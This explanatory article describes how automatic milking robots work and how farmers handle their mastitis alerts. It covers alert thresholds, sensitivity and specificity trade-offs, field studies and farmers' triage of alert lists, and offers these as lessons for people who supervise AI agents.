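# What decades of robotic milking reveal about humans supervising autonomous systems

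## What a milking robot does and what is left to the farmer

A milking robot, or automatic milking system (AMS), is a stall that milks a cow, using a robotic arm to clean her teats and attach the milking cups. The cow walks in by herself, at any hour. In conventional milking, people bring the herd to a milking parlour at fixed times, usually twice a day, and attach the machine to each cow by hand. Vacuum machines have drawn the milk since the late nineteenth century. The robot's new tasks are recognising the cow, preparing her udder, attaching the cups and checking the milk.

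A farmer who installs a milking robot supervises the milking instead of doing it. Many programmers and office workers are now making a comparable change as they hand tasks to AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal through many steps with little human input at each one. Dairy farmers have been supervising robots since 1992. Whether their experience can help people who supervise AI agents depends on what the robot does and what work it leaves to the farmer.

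### One milking, step by step

*The automation of dairy farms*, a 2017 article in the British engineering magazine *Ingenia*, describes a steel stall slightly larger than a cow, with a gate at each end and a feed trough at the front. The cow enters for the feed. A photocell detects her, the rear gate closes, and a scanner reads the electronic tag on her ankle, neck or ear.

The software uses the tag number to look up when the cow was last milked. If that was too recent, the front gate opens and she leaves unmilked. This happens often in barns with free cow traffic, where the cows can reach feed, beds and robot as they please. In *Puzzelen met melkrobots in bestaande stallen* (2025), a guide to fitting robots into existing barns from the Dutch dairy magazine Veeteelt, André de Leeuw of the manufacturer DeLaval estimates that about 80% of robot farms use free traffic. He also estimates that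 a cow who wants the feed but is not yet due sometimes walks to the robot ten times a day. The alternative is guided traffic, in which gates route each cow through the robot on her way between the beds and the feed. Nearly every visit then ends in a milking.

If the cow is due, the arm swings in under her belly, finds its rough position from stored coordinates, and cleans the teats with a water spray and two soft rotating brushes. The rubbing also helps release oxytocin, the hormone that makes her let down her milk. Cleaning is one of the weaker steps. University of Minnesota Extension, the university's advisory service for farmers, cites a European study in which the brushes reached all four teats in only 67% of cleanings, though the best farm managed over 95%. The robot also cannot tell a dirty udder from a clean one, so it cleans both the same way.

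Attaching the cups takes more precision. A laser or similar optical system tracks the teats, which differ from cow to cow and move as she breathes or shifts her weight, and guides the cups on one at a time. A vacuum sensor detects that a cup has gripped something, but this may be the skin of the udder, so a flow sensor checks for milk. If there is none, the cup comes off and the arm tries again. Such retries are routine. *Some indicators of milking robot efficiency* (Gaworski and Maciejak, 2026) examines the records of a single robot on a Polish farm with 44 to 58 cows. In November 2024 the robot made 26,073 attempts to attach a cup during 4,526 visits, or 5.76 per visit, where four would have been enough. The rear teats took 14% more attempts than the front ones. One month on one farm can't establish a general rate, but it gives an idea of how often a robot fails in small ways and corrects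 itself with nobody watching.

A cow's udder has four quarters, each with its own teat. The robot milks and measures each quarter individually and removes each cup when the flow from that teat ends, which avoids overmilking the quarters that empty first. Optical sensors check the milk for blood. Some robots also take a small sample, stain the body cells in it with a dye and count them with a camera. The system can keep milk that falls outside the limits out of the main tank. It also keeps out milk from a cow on antibiotics, but only if somebody has entered her treatment in the computer.

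Finally the robot sprays the teats with disinfectant, the arm withdraws and the front gate opens. A sorting gate can then send the cow back to the herd or into a pen where a person will look at her. The whole visit should take six to eight minutes, according to *Automatic Milking Systems*, a set of targets for robot farms from the agriculture department of New South Wales, Australia (NSW DPI).

### What came free with the manual work

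A person in a parlour milks cows much faster than a robot does. Wageningen University & Research's *Handboek Melkveehouderij 2023-2024*, a Dutch reference book for dairy farmers, estimates that one person can milk 50 to 55 cows an hour in a herringbone parlour with 12 places, where the cows stand at an angle beside a pit, and 100 to 110 in a rotary parlour with 24. A robot milks six to eight an hour, but it keeps up because it hardly ever stops. Milking 60 cows takes one person in the herringbone parlour a little over an hour, twice a day, while a robot that milks each cow two and a half times a day is busy for 15 to 20 hours.

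The two ways of working divide the jobs as follows.

| Job | Conventional milking | Milking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Getting cows to the machine | A person brings the whole herd | Most cows come for the feed; a person brings the rest |
| Cleaning teats | A person sees the dirt and wipes until it is gone | Brushes run a set programme; a person keeps beds and robot clean |
| Checking the milk | A person can look at the first milk from each teat | Sensors measure every quarter; a person checks the cows that the software lists |
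| Attaching cups | A person does it | The arm does it; a person follows up failed milkings and trains new cows |
| Dealing with a breakdown | The milker is standing there | The robot phones someone, day or night |

In the parlour, checking the milk was hardly a separate job. Before putting the cups on, the milker could squeeze a little milk from each teat and see whether it was watery or had clots in it. The milker could also feel if a quarter of the udder was hot or swollen, and see a limp as the cow came in. Nobody had to schedule these checks because they came with the manual work, for every cow, two or three times a day.

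Some milkers surely inspected their cows more carefully than others, and at 50 to 55 cows an hour a milker has little more than a minute for each, at the start and end of a long day. The robot measures every quarter of the udder at every milking and does not get tired. *What information counts when detecting mastitis in automatic milking systems?* (Ekman, Anglart and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such frequent, continuous measurement could improve the detection of udder disease. But University of Minnesota Extension warns that the sensors, though better than they were, might still miss a few cases, and Ingenia concedes that a farmer who knows the herd may notice something a machine does not.

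A farmer with a milking robot has more measurements of the cows than a person milking them ever had, but much less contact with them. Someone now has to decide which cows to look at, when, and on what grounds. Most of the supervisor's difficulties start with these decisions.

### The work that remains

One robot can milk about 50 to 70 cows, according to University of Minnesota Extension. NSW DPI sets the usual target at 150 to 170 milkings per robot per day, and the Polish robot, with about 150 visits a day, was at the bottom of that range. Each milking produces a set of readings for each of the cow's four udder quarters, so one robot produces at least 600 sets a day. No farmer reads them all, so the farmer sets a normal range for each value, often with the supplier's help, and the software lists the cows with readings outside it.

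Farmers read those lists on a screen every day, a job that NSW DPI tells them they cannot dismiss. They look for cows that need their udders checked, have left their feed or have dropped sharply in yield. They also look for incomplete milkings, in which the arm missed a teat or a cup came off early. The target is to keep these below 10% of the day's milkings, so a robot that meets it may still leave more than a dozen a day for someone to review.

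Someone must also bring in the fetch cows, which are those that have not come to the robot in time. A cow may stay away because she is lame, low in the herd's pecking order, or new to the system. Heifers, the young cows entering milk production for the first time, have to learn what the stall is for and take extra time until they do. NSW DPI lists a cow's training and previous experience among the influences on how often she comes to the robot, how often her milking fails and how often the robot stops.

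Somebody must also clean the robot, its camera and the floor around it, adjust its settings to the herd, and do simple repairs. The farm depends on the supplier's mechanics for bigger faults. Somebody must also be willing to take calls from the robot at any hour. University of Minnesota Extension advises farmers to decide who will do this before they buy, because an unprepared owner is likely to be frustrated.

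The same service judges that most farms see no significant reduction in total labour, although the hours become more flexible and the work shifts from milking in the parlour to computer work and equipment maintenance. Farmers seem to know this when they buy, although the reasons they gave in the service's surveys included less labour, as well as a better lifestyle and the chance to milk more cows with only the family.

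### Alerts, stop alarms and a few other terms

An alert is a notice that a cow or a reading looks abnormal and that someone should check it. It can wait for hours. Alerts collect in the alert list, which the farmer reads on a screen, usually once or twice a day. Working through a long list takes patience and judgement. A stop alarm is a call to the farmer's phone because the robot has stopped and needs a person. It may wake the farmer at three in the morning, and it cannot wait long because no cow gets milked until someone responds. NSW DPI's target is fewer than two stop alarms a week.

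Many of the alerts concern mastitis, an inflammation of the udder that usually follows a bacterial infection. In clinical mastitis the milk or the udder is visibly abnormal, while subclinical mastitis can be detected only by a test. The most common test is the somatic cell count, the number of body cells per millilitre of milk. Most of these are immune cells, which gather in an infected quarter of the udder, so a high count suggests infection.

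In *Dertig jaar melkrobot* (Feenstra, 2022), Marcel Hendriks, a sales manager at the Dutch manufacturer Lely, gives an example of an alert. Cow 38 has a raised temperature in her left front quarter, her milk is off-colour, her yield is down, and she is eating and moving less. From these signs the farmer had to work out that she probably had mastitis. Hendriks says that newer software draws the conclusion itself and has become as good at it as the farmer, but this is a seller's estimate, not a trial result. Any such software needs a threshold for raising alerts, and setting it requires a compromise between sensitivity (the share of real cases that trigger an alert), specificity (the share of normal cases that do not) and success rate (the share of alerts that are real cases).

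Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after receiving many that were false or unimportant. Trust calibration means matching one's reliance on a machine to its reliability at each task, because a machine can be good at one task and poor at another. A farmer might sensibly rely on the robot to take the cups off in time but still doubt that it has cleaned all four teats.

### From one Dutch farm to 80,000 robots

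In December 1984 Dutch television showed a robot milking a cow. Its inventors, Rinke Oenema and Roelof Middel, taught at a farm school in Oenkerk and had been working on it since the late 1970s. Finding the teats was the hard part. According to Ingenia, a British prototype, which the Silsoe Research Institute described in 1993, failed in almost a fifth of 1,440 attempts to attach a cup during a test on ten cows.

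The first commercial robot started work on a Dutch farm in 1992. Feenstra describes a first decade in which robots could not find teats, the milk was often poor, mechanics worked overtime and maintenance costs soared. Farmers also had to learn a completely different way of managing a herd. So many threw their robots out in frustration that robotic milking got a bad reputation. At least fifteen makes came onto the market, but only five were left by 2022. From 2000 to 2004, a European research project studied how robotic milking affected farmers' daily routine, costs and udder health, and sales picked up in earnest from 2005. Lely and DeLaval, the two largest makers, estimated that about 80,000 robots were at work worldwide in 2022, up from 800 in 2000.

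*Voor het eerst meer melkrobotbedrijven dan visgraatmelkstallen* (Melkvee, 2022) reported that 4,723 Dutch farms had milking robots in May 2022, outnumbering farms with herringbone parlours for the first time. *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (Mons, 2024) gives 14,239 dairy farms for 2023, of which 9,510 milked conventionally. That leaves 4,729 with robots, or one in three. The number of robot farms had barely changed since 2022, and their share rose mainly because other farms closed.

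In July 2026, SEGES (2026), the Danish farm advisory organisation, counted robots in 40% of the herds in Denmark's milk-recording scheme, up from 37% a year earlier (SEGES 2025). Those herds held 34% of the cows. *Development of AMS [Automatic Milking System] in the Nordic countries*, which covers 1996 to 2014, reports that growth in Denmark stopped after the 2008 crisis and that the number of robot farms fell in 2012. The suggested reason is that a fast parlour or a rotary becomes more attractive on big farms. The 2026 count fits that explanation, since Danish herds with robots average about 236 cows, enough for about four robots, while conventional herds average about 313.

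Dairy Global's *Nordic region* (2022) reports that 31% of farms in the Nordic countries had robots at the end of 2020, with 35% of the cows and 38% of the milk. The Norwegian dairy cooperative TINE says that 1,315 farms, about half of the country's robot farms, share their robots' data with the national herd records, which implies a total of some 2,600. University of Minnesota Extension reports that robots are becoming more common in the United States, especially in the Upper Midwest and the Northeast, but gives no figure. Its economic analysis suggests that they will spread more easily on smaller farms. A farm with 120 to 240 cows may do better with robots than with a new parlour, but on a 1,500-cow dairy, robots would be as profitable as a parlour only if each cow gave four to five pounds more milk a day with them.

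### Why the case is informative

Few other groups have supervised autonomous machines for as long as dairy farmers, on as many separate sites and with as few staff. Two thirds of Dutch farms and 60% of Danish herds still use conventional milking, so they can serve as a comparison group. The comparison is imperfect because farmers choose whether to buy robots, and those who do may differ from their neighbours in herd size, debt or how much they like software. Studies that follow the same farms before and after the change avoid only part of this problem, because a farm that installs a robot often builds a new barn at the same time. The date of a study also matters, because the robots of the 1990s were much worse than those on sale now.

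The person supervising a milking robot usually bears the losses when something goes wrong. A farmer who ignores a correct alert loses the milk, pays the vet and may lose the cow. If farmers still skip alerts or rely on the robot where they should not, indifference is probably not the reason, so it makes sense to look at how the alerts are designed and at the farmer's working day.

Researchers can check a cow's health without relying on the robot, because a vet can feel the udder and a laboratory can count the cells in the milk or culture the bacteria. They can therefore count the sick cows that the robot missed as well as the healthy ones that it flagged, and check whether a farmer was right not to act on an alert.

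## Choosing when the machine should raise an alert

Milking robots come with preset limits, and a cow goes on the alert list when a reading passes one of them. Many systems let the farmer change these limits. A farmer who never does accepts the manufacturer's compromise between missing sick cows and listing healthy ones. Dairy Herd Management's *Fighting Mastitis with the Help of Robots and Smart Technology* suggests more sensitive settings when the risk of mastitis is high and less sensitive ones when the herd's milk quality is stable.

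### From readings to alerts

Electrical conductivity is still the most widely used reading, according to *Machine learning-based clinical mastitis detection in dairy cows* (2025). Milk conducts electricity because of the salts dissolved in it. The cells of a healthy udder keep most of the blood's sodium and chloride out of the milk, but inflammation breaks the seals between those cells, so salt leaks in and conductivity rises. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues point out in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (2010) that conductivity also changes with the milk's temperature and fat content, so a high reading does not prove that a quarter is infected.

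Colour sensors shine red, green and blue light at the milk and measure how much comes back. They add a little information to conductivity readings. Cell counters measure the immune response more directly. Some mix the milk with a reagent that turns it to gel when it contains many cells, so they don't need a camera. Yield is useful because an inflamed udder gives less milk. The milking interval, the time since the cow was last milked, matters because a very sick cow may not come to the robot. The sensors then have no milk to measure, and her absence may be the only sign that she is ill.

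Cows differ so much that a single reading is hard to interpret, so the software usually compares an udder quarter with the cow's other quarters or with its own recent readings. The robots in one Dutch study raised a conductivity alert when a quarter read 20% higher than the cow's lowest quarter at two milkings in a row and the running average over three milkings was also more than 20% higher. Waiting for a second milking filters out some accidental readings but delays the alert by several hours.

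No alert threshold cleanly separates sick cows from healthy ones, because mastitis varies in severity. At any time, 10 to 20% of cows have some inflammation, ranging from a slightly raised cell count to an illness that can kill. The readings of mild cases overlap with those of healthy cows, so lowering the threshold catches more sick cows but also flags more healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse. Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error, but a farmer with a given robot can only reduce one by increasing the other.

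### Counting the errors

Every milking falls into one of four groups. A sick cow gets an alert (a true alert) or does not (a missed case), and a healthy cow gets an alert (a false alert) or does not (a correct pass). Four measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed cases)
- Specificity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false alerts)
- Success rate = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)
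- False alert rate = 1,000 × false alerts ÷ all cow milkings

Researchers prefer sensitivity and specificity because these do not depend on how common the disease is. A farmer sees only the alerts, so Hogeveen and colleagues recommend the success rate and the false alert rate for practical use. Since nearly all milkings are healthy, a specificity of 99% means about 10 false alerts per 1,000 milkings, and each further percentage point lost adds about 10 more.

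Even a low rate of false alerts can produce more false alerts than true ones, because healthy milkings far outnumber sick ones. Suppose a herd of 100 cows has 270 milkings a day, and the cow has clinical mastitis at 0.5% of them, or 1.35 a day. With a sensitivity of 80%, the robot raises about 1.1 true alerts a day. With a specificity of 99%, it also raises 2.7 false ones, so 29% of alerts are real. If specificity drops to 90%, false alerts rise to 27 a day and 4% of alerts are real.

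| Milkings with clinical mastitis | Specificity | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1.1 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.04% | 99% | 0.09 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.04% | 90% | 0.09 | 27 | 0.3% |

The lower two rows use the share that Hogeveen and colleagues give for real farms, four cases per 10,000 milkings. How cases are counted can explain some of the difference between the two shares. If the herd has 30 cases a year and each counts once, cases make up about 0.03% of milkings. If the milk stays abnormal for six days and each of those milkings counts, the share is about 0.5%. At either share, most alerts from a fairly accurate robot will lead the farmer to a healthy-looking cow.

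Catching a few more cases can add many false alerts. In a trial of an in-line cell counter on a Norwegian research farm, the system found 80% of clinical cases at a specificity of 90%, but only 60% at 99%. In the 100-cow herd with the 0.5% share, the looser setting would catch about two more milkings from sick cows a week and add about 170 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how ill the extra cows are.

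### When does an alert count as correct?

A robot raises alerts at milkings, while a farmer may notice a swollen udder at any time of day. Researchers therefore set a time window to decide whether an alert matches a case of mastitis. For example, they may count an alert as true if someone finds mastitis within the next 24 hours. Changing the width of this window can greatly change a system's measured performance, even when the alerts stay the same.

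In an early test of five robot models on six Danish farms, described in *Detection of clinical mastitis in automatic milking systems*, Rasmussen and Bjerring collected the first milk from each quarter just before the robot milked the cow and compared it with the robot's alerts. Sensitivity was 13 to 50% when only alerts from the same milking counted, and 43 to 100% when any alert from the previous week counted. The longer period also gave healthy cows more chances to trigger a false alert, and specificity fell to 35% in the worst herd, where the sensors were badly calibrated. Each farm supplied only 4 to 18 abnormal milkings, so the individual percentages are rough.

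The right width for the time window depends on what the farmer will do with the alert. If the window is very wide, an alert can count as correct even though the farmer checked the cow, found nothing wrong and dismissed it as false. An alert that comes a day after the farmer has found the sick cow is also useless. Hogeveen and colleagues recommend a window of at most 48 hours for clinical mastitis, but the studies they reviewed used windows ranging from the same milking to 17 days. Sensitivity and specificity tended to be higher in the studies with wider windows.

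### The 80/99 target

The usual benchmark comes from ISO 20966, *Automatic milking installations* (2007), the international standard for milking robots, which ISO confirmed as current in 2023. Researchers generally quote its target for detecting abnormal milk as at least 80% sensitivity and at least 99% specificity, though a large Bavarian study from 2022 gives the sensitivity target as 70% and *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* (2023) gives it as 90%. The target is in Annex C, which DIN, the German standards body, marks as informative in its published table of contents. The target is an example of how to evaluate a system, and a robot that misses it can still comply with the standard.

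Hogeveen and colleagues concluded in 2010 that none of the detection models published since 1992 was good enough. Three models in their table did reach both percentages, with sensitivities of 80, 83 and 100%. But researchers had tested each on a single farm, with between 18 and 48 cases or sick milkings, and allowed windows of two to seven days. On commercial farms, with windows of less than a day, models with a specificity of about 99% found only 32 to 47% of abnormal quarter milkings. Performance on one well-run research farm is evidently a poor guide to how a system will perform elsewhere.

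In 2021, seven specialists working through the International Dairy Federation found that there was still no published model that met the target. The most informative test since then is by Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*. Trained technicians visited 114 Bavarian farms with robots from four makers and examined the udder and first milk of every cow, whether or not she was on an alert list. Of the 7,096 cows analysed, 239 had visibly abnormal milk, and most of these cases were mild. None of the makers could supply a definition of clinical mastitis, so the researchers tested each maker's general warning of udder trouble.

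| Maker | Factory rule for an alert | Sensitivity | Specificity | Success rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | Index of conductivity, blood and milking interval reaches 1.4 | 61% | 89% | 19% |
| GEA | Conductivity differs by 30% or more between quarters over four milkings | 76% | 79% | 11% |
| Lely | Deviations in yield, conductivity, temperature or cell count | 78% | 86% | 18% |
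| Lemmer-Fullwood | Conductivity 35% off the quarter's ten-day average, or above a fixed limit | 68% | 92% | 18% |

Bausewein and colleagues call the sensitivity satisfactory because the margin of error includes 80% for three of the makers. That judgement is generous, since all four estimates are below 80% and the margins are wide, with only 37 to 78 sick cows per maker. Specificity clearly fell short. Raising the limit on DeLaval's index improved specificity markedly but sharply reduced sensitivity.

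Newer software has not removed the trade-off. *Application of precision livestock farming*, a review published in March 2026, found 49 articles on programs that turn sensor readings into mastitis alerts. The best combined result was a sensitivity of 82 to 95% with a specificity of 93 to 95%, which would give the 100-cow herd 13 to 19 false alerts a day. A specificity of 99.8% would reduce that to one false alert every two days, but sensitivity fell to 38 to 53%.

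In *Sensor-based mastitis management in automatic milking system farms*, a doctoral thesis supervised partly by DeLaval, Johan Bonestroo (2022) proposes that a detection system built on cases found by its users can never perform better than those users. "Never" may be too strong, since software can average out the mistakes of many observers. But if farmers systematically overlook mild cases, software trained on their records will learn to treat those cows as healthy, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error.

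### What the law requires when nobody looks at the milk

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 853/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) requires milk from every animal to be checked for abnormalities "by the milker or a method achieving similar results", and prohibits the use of abnormal milk for human consumption. It therefore permits sensors in place of a person, but sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity for them. Bausewein and colleagues cite an estimate that people milking in a parlour find about 80% of clinical cases. If that is right, the robots in Bavaria came close to a human standard for finding abnormal milk, though they also raised many false alerts.

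Food safety requires a faster alert than the treatment of sick cows. A farmer can treat a cow the next day, but once her milk enters the tank, it mixes with milk from the other cows. The robot would therefore have to recognise abnormal milk during that milking and divert it automatically. At the specificities measured in Bavaria, diverting milk on every alert would waste the milk of 8 to 21% of the cows counted as healthy. Many of those cows probably have subclinical mastitis, but their milk looks normal, and the farmer may sell it as long as the herd's bulk milk averages no more than 400,000 cells per millilitre over three months.

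Since the robots have no specific alert for clinical mastitis, the decision stays with the farmer. *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that the German agriculture ministry issued a list of measures for robot farms in 2012, which advises farmers to check the alert lists and the herd at least twice a day and to examine every flagged cow immediately. This would be easy with three false alerts a day, but much harder with 27.

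### Which errors farmers prefer

In *Mastitis alert preferences of farmers milking with automatic milking systems* (2012), Mollenhorst and colleagues studied what farmers want from an alert. They used adaptive conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products and a computer picks each new question based on earlier answers, to measure how much of one quality a person will give up for another. The farmers wanted few false alerts above all, and would rather accept lower sensitivity than lower specificity. They also wanted alerts to emphasise severe cases and to come in good time, which *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* gives as no more than 24 hours before the signs appear.

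Farmers lose money on every sick cow, yet they would rather miss some than get more false alerts, because a false alert makes more work in a robot barn than in a parlour. The milker in a parlour already has the cow at hand, while a farmer with a robot has to find her among the others, fetch her and hold her still, usually to learn that nothing is visibly wrong. A missed mild case may clear up without treatment. The preference is reasonable for mild mastitis but dangerous for severe mastitis, so it makes sense that the farmers also asked for alerts that tell the two apart.

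### Can more information pick out the real cases?

A farmer who cannot check every cow on the alert list might decide which to check using other information, such as a cow's age or whether she has had mastitis before. Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues tested whether this works in *Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems* (2010). They collected two years of data from a Dutch research farm where four Lely robots milked about 250 cows. The robots raised 11,156 alerts, an average of 15 a day. Only 159 were true, a success rate of 1.4%, even though the specificity was 97.8%.

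Sensitivity was 70%, since 68 of the 227 recorded cases had no matching alert. Most of these cases were missed because only alerts from the day staff recorded the case counted as matches. Including alerts from the day before reduced the misses to 28 and raised sensitivity to 88%.

The researchers used a naive Bayesian network, a simple way of combining clues. It starts from the overall odds that an alert is true and multiplies them by a ratio for each clue, namely how common the clue is among true alerts divided by how common it is among false ones:

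odds after the clues = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

On this farm, the starting odds that an alert was true were 159 to 10,997, or about 1 to 69. Very high conductivity was 2.2 times as common among true alerts as among false ones. A drop in yield of more than 40% was 5.2 times as common, and an alert from both the conductivity and colour sensors was 5.1 times as common. Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios gives odds of about 0.85 to 1, a probability of 46%, for an alert with all three features. That is probably too high, because the method treats the clues as independent, and conductivity contributes to two of them. Still, it shows how several moderate clues can raise a 1.4% chance enough to clearly justify a walk to the barn.

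Adding the cow's history to the details of the alert hardly helped the network tell true alerts from false ones. Steeneveld and colleagues measured how often it would give a randomly chosen true alert a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 50%. The network scored 62% using the cow's age, stage of lactation, earlier cell counts and earlier mastitis, 75% using details of the alert itself, and 78% using both. The gain from 75% to 78% could have been chance. Cows with mastitis differ in their history from cows without it, but many of the falsely flagged cows probably had subclinical mastitis, so their histories looked much like those of the clinical cases.

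In a test on cows not used to build the network, combining both kinds of information removed 35% of the false alerts but also 10% of the true ones. That left 47 true alerts among 2,410, so the success rate rose only from 1.4% to 2%. Simple shortcuts did worse. Checking only the alerts with very high conductivity would have missed 55% of the true ones, and checking only cows with no other alert in the preceding days would have missed half.

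The staff checked only about 40% of the alerts, so some "false" alerts may have been real cases that nobody looked at. The farm also moved cows with mastitis to another barn, which makes the exact numbers hard to apply elsewhere. But it is plausible that ranking alerts by probability would help a farmer decide which cows to check first, though shortening a long list would still leave out some sick cows.

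### Four kinds of alert instead of one

A 2021 review of the field argued that the single target was part of the problem, because a general mastitis alert covers both a cow that could die by evening and one with slightly altered milk that may recover on her own. The review proposed separate alerts for four situations, each designed around what the farmer would do next.

| Situation | What the farmer does | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time window |
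|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe clinical mastitis | Examines and treats the cow at once | Over 95%, ideally near 100% | Over 99% | At most 12 hours |
| Subclinical, mild or moderate clinical mastitis | Monitors her and checks her in a weekly round | Over 80% | Over 99.5% | About 7 days |
| Infection at drying off | Decides whether she needs antibiotics | Over 95% | Over 95% | None; the answer is due on the day |
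| Worsening udder health in the herd | Looks for the cause with the vet | Over 80% | Over 99% | Weeks |

A farmer dries off a cow by stopping milking so that she can rest before her next calf. Many farmers used to give every cow antibiotics at this stage, but concern about resistant bacteria has led more of them to treat only infected cows. Missing an infection and treating a healthy cow are both undesirable, so the proposal sets the same minimum for sensitivity and specificity.

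The biggest gain comes from giving the software more time to detect mild cases. In the proposal's example, a herd of 100 cows has 77 subclinical, mild or moderate cases a year. If the software assesses each cow once a week, using several days of readings, it makes 5,200 assessments a year. At the required performance, it finds 62 of the cases and raises about 25 false alerts, so about 70% of its alerts are correct. If it instead assessed cows at each of the herd's 98,550 milkings a year, the same specificity would produce nearly 500 false alerts. A longer window gives the software more data for each decision and fewer chances to be wrong.

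With severe mastitis, there is no time for such a delay. The same herd has only about three severe cases a year, and the example assumes two assessments per cow per day, or 73,000 a year. Even a specificity of 99% would produce about 730 false alerts a year, or two a day, and a success rate below 0.5%. The specialists expected many of these alerts to come from cows with mild or moderate mastitis, which would be worth examining anyway. They may be right, but if the farmer finds a mildly ill cow almost every time, he or she will soon stop treating the alert as urgent.

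The specialists expected that systems could meet the requirement for severe cases, a sensitivity near 100%, because severe mastitis affects milk and yield so strongly, but they acknowledged that no one had studied this. They pointed out that a cow can become gravely ill within hours of a normal milking and then never walk to the robot. An alert based on milk alone would miss her, so the system would need other information, such as an overdue visit or a fall in activity, and a person would have to look for signs of illness when bringing in fetch cows. One of the seven specialists worked for DeLaval, which sells such systems. That is a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the expectation wrong.

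Such a test would have to be large. In Bavaria the technicians examined more than 7,000 cows and found three severe cases. To be 95% confident that a system's sensitivity exceeded 95%, researchers would need to see it catch about 60 severe cases without missing one. At three cases a year per 100 cows, that would take a year in 20 herds of 100 cows.

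## Working through the daily alert list

Whether a sick cow receives treatment depends on both the accuracy of the alert list and what the farmer does with it. Researchers know much less about the farmer's response. At a conference in June, Roelofs and van Knegsel (2026) pointed out in *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection* that many studies measure sensor accuracy, but few follow an alert through to the farmer's decision and the effect on the animal.

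The most informative study is still a small Dutch one by Klaske Buma, a veterinary student supervised mostly by Ruurd Jorritsma. Henk Hogeveen tweeted from a meeting that farmers in the study checked only 3.5% of their mastitis alerts and so missed 74% of cases. Almost every Dutch farming magazine picked up the result, so he described the study in a blog post, *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013).

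### Seven farms and 421 alerts

The study covered seven farms around one village in the north of the Netherlands, all using Lely Astronaut robots. Buma visited each farm five times and asked the farmer about the alerts on that day's list. Milk from all four quarters of every cow on the list was then examined for clots and other visible changes, and tested for subclinical mastitis. This included cows the farmer had not looked at, so Buma could count the cases farmers had passed over.

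| | Clinical mastitis | Subclinical mastitis | No mastitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New alerts | 30 | 47 | 150 | 227 |
| Repeated alerts (cow already listed earlier) | 9 | 81 | 104 | 194 |
| Total | 39 | 128 | 254 | 421 |

Hogeveen's table shows that 104 of the 194 repeated alerts, or 54%, were unrelated to mastitis. He writes 46% in the text, but that is the share that did involve mastitis, so he probably swapped the two figures.

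The farmers had checked 15 of the 421 alerts. Ten of the cows they checked had clinical mastitis, two had subclinical mastitis and three had neither. The farmers had not found the other 29 clinical cases, 74% of the total, by the time of the visit. Hogeveen qualifies this with "(yet)", since they may have found some of them later.

### What the farmers' selection achieved

The farmers clearly had some idea which alerts to take seriously. Of the 15 they checked, ten were clinical cases, a success rate of 67%. Only 9% of all alerts were clinical cases, so 15 random checks would have found one or two. With so few checks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, but even 38% is about four times the rate expected by chance.

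They still found only 26% of the flagged cases. If a robot met the 80% sensitivity target and the farmer found 26% of the cases it flagged, the farmer would find about 21% of all cases through the list and would have to notice the rest in some other way.

To find the other 29 cases, the farmers would have had to check another 406 alerts, or 14 for each extra case, compared with 1.5 for each case they did find. A full list averaged 12 cows a day, while the farmers checked fewer than one every two days. If it takes five minutes to find and examine a cow, which is only a guess, checking the whole list would take an hour a day. Each extra case would take 70 minutes to find, which is a lot of work when it may be only a few clots in the milk.

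### How they chose

The farmers said they checked a cow if her milk production had changed alarmingly. They also checked her if there were clots on the milk filter and her milk had high conductivity or she had a failed milking. The filter is a sock that many cows' milk passes through on its way to the tank, so clots show that one of them has abnormal milk, and the robot's readings help the farmer work out which. The farmers left a cow alone if the filter was clean, her production was steady, she kept reappearing on the list, or they had no time.

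Other farmers may be less systematic. Steeneveld and colleagues cite a large Dutch survey from 2009 in which 65% of farmers with robots had no explicit rule for choosing which cows to check. Another 23% relied on details of the alert, such as the conductivity value, and 12% relied on the cow's history.

The Dutch data give some support to the rule of skipping repeated alerts. Of the new alerts, 13% were clinical cases, compared with 5% of the repeated ones, so a farmer with time for only a few checks should start with the new ones. But nine of the 39 clinical cases were among the repeats, and 42% of the repeats were subclinical cases, twice the share among new alerts. A cow who keeps reappearing on the list often has an inflammation that the farmer cannot see. A weekly test, like the round that specialists proposed in 2021 for mild cases, would probably suit her better than a daily check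 or none.

### Alarm fatigue or triage?

One explanation for the low response is alarm fatigue. Farmers may have walked to so many healthy cows that they no longer respond properly, even to alerts that deserve it. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* (Lee, Tedeschi and Seo, 2026) lists alarm fatigue among the obstacles to using sensors on farms. The other explanation is triage, in which farmers with little time check the cows most likely to be seriously ill and knowingly leave the rest.

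The 67% success rate supports the view that farmers were triaging alerts, since farmers who had stopped paying attention would have done no better than chance. It does not rule out fatigue, because a tired farmer may still react to the most glaring alerts. Whether the triage worked depends largely on how ill the 29 missed cows were, since leaving mild cases for a few days may be sensible but missing severe ones is a failure.

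Hogeveen does not report how severe the missed cases were, but most were probably mild. In the Bavarian field test, only three of the 239 cows with visibly abnormal milk were severely ill, and at that rate 29 cases would include at most one severe case. Claudia Kamphuis, who wrote her doctorate on detecting mastitis with robots, says in Melkvee's *Melkrobot leert beter mastitis op te sporen* that milkers in a parlour miss mild cases too. Hogeveen adds that many farmers who see a few clots when milking by hand squirt out a little more milk and deliver the rest if it looks normal. The missed cases still matter under the EU ban on abnormal milk.

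Hogeveen also asked whether missing these cases was bad for mastitis control, and answered, "Well I do not know." He did not know how many of the cows would recover untreated, or whether treatment a few days later would work as well. Bonestroo found that cell counts usually recover within three to four weeks of a case of mastitis. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether earlier treatment would have shortened the recovery.

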